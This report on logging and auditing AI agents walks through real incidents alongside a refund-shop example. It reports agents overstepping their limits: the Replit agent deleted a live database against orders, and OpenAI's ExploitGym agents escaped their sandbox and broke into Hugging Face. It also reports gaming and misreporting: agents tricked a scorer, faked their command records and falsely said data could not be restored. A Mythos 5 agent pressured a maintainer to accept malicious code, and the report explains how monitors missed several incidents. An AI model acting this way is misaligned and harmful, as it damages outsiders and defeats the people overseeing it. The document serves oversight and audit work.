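In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that sells programming tools. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. The agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin described the episode on X as it unfolded.

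The freeze existed only as an instruction. The agent had delete access to the live application's database, and no software outside the model blocked the deletion. Lemkin discovered the loss himself and questioned the agent. It responded that it had run the command without permission and that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway and restored it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and promised a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. The separation matters most because it protects live data regardless of how the agent interprets its instructions.

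### The break-in at Hugging Face

A year later, agents at OpenAI got past much stronger barriers. The company was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well AI systems can exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. Some tasks had mistakes that made them impossible, and agents given one of these often looked for ways to cheat. They began exchanging messages through an internal service that supplied software packages, and some also used it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

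The sandbox failed, but people could have stopped the tests two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI says in its technical report that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator rights over it. They rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents started a new message board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several warnings that the company missed or didn't act on.

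OpenAI's escalation therefore failed, as did its restrictions. The alert reached people, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI has since begun to define which findings staff must escalate and who may stop a test.

Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its own infrastructure. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, including two that Hugging Face had already replaced after the break-in. Hugging Face's records also contained the address of OpenAI's package service. The two companies identified the attacker by comparing their records.

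OpenAI has since tightened network access and added more layers of isolation. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on software that stops a test when nobody answers an alert.

### A British test that reached a real software project

In a test later that month, AISI gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do. The agents could therefore reach outsiders without escaping the test environment. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions outside the test's limits in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious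 code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

The agents' internet access was too broad, the test had no dedicated live monitoring, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. General security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

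AISI now requires a justification for internet access. It is also introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test, and extra checks that each task has a permitted solution.

The maintainer stopped a dangerous action, which few of the testers in Anthropic's trial did. Their situations differ because a maintainer knows the project and has reason to distrust a stranger's code. One refusal doesn't show how often people catch dangerous actions, and AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result.

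### Near misses inside Anthropic

Incident reports usually describe controls that failed. Anthropic has also published three cases in which its automated reviewer stopped an agent that was working for its own staff:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, the agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of containers and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors.
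- When a user asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent chose a role with full administrative control.

In each case, the agent then found a safer method or asked the user. The agents were trying to finish a task and went further than the user wanted, apparently without instructions from an attacker. The same pattern appears in Anthropic's internal log of actual misbehaviour. Anthropic mentions an agent that deleted shared code branches after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and one that attempted changes to a live database.

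An organisation can turn near misses into tests without waiting for damage. The first case suggests testing what the refund agent does when a refund to the original card fails. The agent should tell a clerk, but it might try another card on the account.

Near misses are weak evidence of how well a control works overall. Anthropic could have published the same three cases whether its reviewer had stopped three of three such actions or three of thirty. To calculate a catch rate, the company would also need to count the harmful actions that got through, some of which go unnoticed.

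### Missing denominators and unreported incidents

AISI's report is unusual because it gives the number of runs. Mythos 5 went beyond the limits in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These rates are still hard to interpret because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The test conditions were also far from ordinary use, so a company can't use the 21% rate to estimate how often Mythos 5 would attack outsiders during office tasks.

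Most incident reports don't include the total number of actions taken, which is needed to calculate an error rate. If two companies each report one wrongful deletion a year, one may have made 1,000 deletions and the other ten million.

Many incidents also go unreported because nobody notices them. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 stored transcripts of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. A configuration mistake had given the models internet access, although their prompts stated that they had none. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the activity, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

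The first search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for outside investigators. They contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had a model review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious. The first search had found the other three incidents only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts and decided to look.

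Reported incidents can rise because agents are behaving worse, more of them are in use, or companies are searching harder. The Decoder reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. Until they do, a company may report the most incidents only because it searches most thoroughly.

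After an incident, companies often check whether a newer control would have stopped it. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic found that the automated reviewer in Claude Code would have blocked two of its first three incidents. Replaying old cases takes little effort and is worth doing, but developers already know these cases, so success on them is weaker evidence that a control would stop new incidents.

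### What the logs showed about the Hugging Face attack

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The researchers established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

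The transcripts also suggest that the break-in at Hugging Face was meant to help agents trick the automatic scorer, although stealing answers to the tasks was the more obvious motive. Many agents already believed that their tasks were impossible, and their reasoning and messages were mostly about how the scorer worked and how to trick it. Network records alone would have shown the theft but not its purpose.

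To check how complete their transcripts were, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The shop can run a similar check by picking 100 refunds from its bank statement and finding the log entry for each. If it finds all 100, the 3/*n* rule from the testing section puts the share of unlogged refunds below 3%. The sample has to come from the bank statement because a sample of the log can't include refunds the agent never logged.

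Some questions remained open despite this unusual amount of evidence:

- **Timing.** The transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. The researchers had to reconstruct these, and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions.
- **Missing activity.** Most transcripts lacked a small part of what the agent had done, partly because resets had erased recent history.
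- **False records.** In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, the record showed one command when the agent had actually run another. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.
- **Later changes.** By 19 July, agents had administrator rights over the system that stored the messages. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, so agents could have altered some of them first. The researchers thought this unlikely.

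The researchers also had too much material to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it, although that model had taken part in the attack. It made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless description.

OpenAI also chose which dates and questions the report covered, and could remove non-public information from it. The researchers say they noted every important removal. But the report did not cover the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July or the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

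Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI tools helped the company reconstruct an attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when the work would usually take days. The first commercial models it tried refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to a model running on its own machines. An organisation that plans to use AI to read its logs should test before an emergency whether its chosen model will analyse an attack.

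### What a useful log entry contains

A reviewer needs to reconstruct one action without asking the agent what happened. The table shows a log entry for the customer whose account the shop wrongly closed over three returns.

| Field | Example | What it lets a reviewer check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Proposed 9 May, 14:32:07; approved 15:10:44; carried out 15:10:45 | Order of events and length of review |
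| System version | Model, prompt version 12, list of tools and permissions | Whether a recent change caused the error |
| Instruction | "Check accounts with three or more returns in a week" | Whether the agent went beyond its task |
| Proposed action | Close account 88213 | Whether the approved action is the one that ran |
| Data relied on | Three returns, 3–9 May, with the reasons recorded that day | Whether the facts were wrong or the agent misread them |
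| Rule applied | Closures need a supervisor's approval | Whether the right control operated |
| Approver | Supervisor 17, request open for six seconds | Who decided, and how carefully |
| Result | Account closed, notice sent | What the shop must reverse |

The entry should contain the data the agent had when it acted. If it only links to the customer's record and a clerk later corrects the reason for a return, the reviewer will see facts that the agent never had. The shop should also log refused requests, actions blocked by a rule and approval requests that nobody answered. Without these entries, it can't count false blocks or find the customers whose valid claims the agent turned down.

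The six-second review is the most revealing detail in the example, because if the entry recorded only the supervisor's name, the closure would look properly checked.

### Why the agent's explanation isn't enough

An agent's answer to why it acted is more text from the same model and may be wrong, so a saved copy is not a reliable record of the facts. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore his database when he could. If he had believed it, he might have given up on the data.

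Reasoning that a model writes during a task is better evidence, but it can also mislead. On 30 July, Anthropic said that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It later wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on the models' stated beliefs.

During its incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It also more readily admitted possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Its stated belief therefore doesn't seem to explain the attacks. One of Anthropic's monitors accepted the same reasoning and would have missed the incident.

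An organisation should therefore keep the agent's reasoning as one piece of evidence and label it as the agent's account. The log entry should come from the software that carries out the action. For a refund, that is the payment system, which records the amount paid regardless of what the agent wrote. Anthropic applies a similar idea before an action runs by withholding the agent's explanations from its automated reviewer.

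### How chained hashes reveal changes

A manager who approved a bad refund, or an attacker with administrator rights, may want to alter the log afterwards. Chained hashes make such changes visible. A *hash function* turns an entry of any length into a short code, and the same entry always produces the same code. In a chain, the software calculates each code from the new entry and the previous code.

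A toy version computes each refund's code by multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the refund in dollars and keeping the last three digits. The first refund uses 0 as the previous code. Later, someone changes the second refund from $900 to $90.

| Entry | Original refund | Original code | Refund after the change | Recalculated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | 030 | $30 | 030 |
| 2 | $900 | 110 | $90 | 300 |
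| 3 | $45 | 815 | $45 | 145 |

The third entry still shows $45, but its code no longer matches the stored 815. Each code depends on the ones before it, so an auditor who recalculates the chain can see where the mismatch begins. The toy rule is easy to get around, since a second refund of $1,900 would also give 110. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same code.

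The chain alone won't stop someone who can rewrite the whole log, because they can recalculate every later code. The shop should therefore send the latest code to an outsider, such as its auditor, every hour. Changing or deleting an entry from before the last delivery would then produce a mismatch with the auditor's copy.

Chained hashes also can't detect entries that were false when written or events that nobody logged. If OpenAI had chained the transcripts in which agents faked their commands, the hashes would still have matched. An organisation still has to compare its log with independent records, and the agent must have no access to the software that writes the log.

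### How long to keep logs

The EU AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months isn't always enough. This duty also starts in December 2027 at the earliest.

US federal rules require private employers to keep job applications and other hiring records for one year from the date of the record or the decision, whichever is later. This probably covers the score that a screening model gives an applicant. Applicants generally have 180 or 300 days to file a discrimination charge, depending on the state, so the year covers the whole filing period. If someone files a charge, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case is over. Lenders must keep most consumer credit applications for 25 months after telling the applicant the result.

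An organisation can work out the minimum time to keep its logs by adding the time people need to notice the harm, the time it gives them to complain and the time it takes to resolve a complaint. Suppose most of the shop's customers discover a wrongful closure within four months, then have six months to complain, and the shop needs up to three months to settle a complaint. The shop should keep its logs for at least 4 + 6 + 3 = 13 months.

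If the shop kept its logs for only six months, it would already have deleted the evidence when a customer who noticed a problem after four months complained three months later. The customer in the first section took five months to notice. Under the 13-month rule, she could wait another five months before complaining, and the shop would still have three months to review her case with the full record.

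Anthropic's fourth incident shows that logs must also be kept long enough for investigators to find problems. The test took place in January, and the company found the incident in August. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after six months, it could not have found the incident in them or notified the affected organisation.

The shop could shorten the general period to ten months if every complaint automatically stopped the deletion of that customer's logs. But a reviewer who finds a fault also has to look for other customers with the same problem, and the shop might already have deleted their logs. The extra three months are probably worth keeping for closures, but probably not for a $5 refund that the agent paid correctly.

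### Privacy and the order to keep ChatGPT conversations

Keeping logs for a long time conflicts with privacy. European data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. A refund log can reveal what a customer buys, where she lives and, if she returned a medical device, something about her health. The longer an organisation keeps its logs, the more data a thief could steal or a curious employee could read.

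A court can also extend the retention period. In May 2025, a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted to know whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally erased deleted conversations within 30 days, and it objected that the order would break its privacy commitments to users who had nothing to do with the case.

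The order covered ordinary consumer accounts and many business customers, but not those whose contracts ruled out storage. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but it had to keep the data it had already saved. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

Both sides had a reasonable argument. If OpenAI had deleted the conversations, nobody could have checked what ChatGPT had reproduced. But nobody knew in advance which conversations mattered, so the order covered the private questions of millions of people. A court can't order a company to preserve data it never recorded, so not recording data is a stronger protection than a deletion date in a privacy policy.

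The shop can reduce the conflict in several ways without losing its ability to review decisions:

- **Log only what the decision used.** The entry needs the three returns and their reasons but not the customer's full purchase history.
- **Remove secrets before writing.** Passwords and card numbers have no use in a review. Hugging Face's attack log referred to stolen credentials, which was one reason to analyse it in-house.
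- **Separate names from actions.** Entries can use a customer number, with the list of names in another system that few people can open. The shop should log each lookup.
- **Delete in stages.** The shop could erase the full chat after three months but keep the structured entry for 13. A complaint would pause deletion for that case.

Deleting personal data can break a chain of hashes, because an auditor can't recalculate a hash from a missing entry. The shop can prevent this by storing the personal details outside the chain and putting only their hash in the entry. When the retention period ends, the shop erases the details, and an auditor can still verify the chain. The shop should add a long random number to the details before hashing them and erase that number as well. Otherwise, someone could recover a phone number by hashing every possible number until one matched.

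After 13 months, the shop can delete the individual entries and keep monthly totals of the closures the agent proposed, those supervisors refused and those the shop later reversed. These totals contain no customer names, and the shop can still use them to see whether its error rate has changed from year to year.
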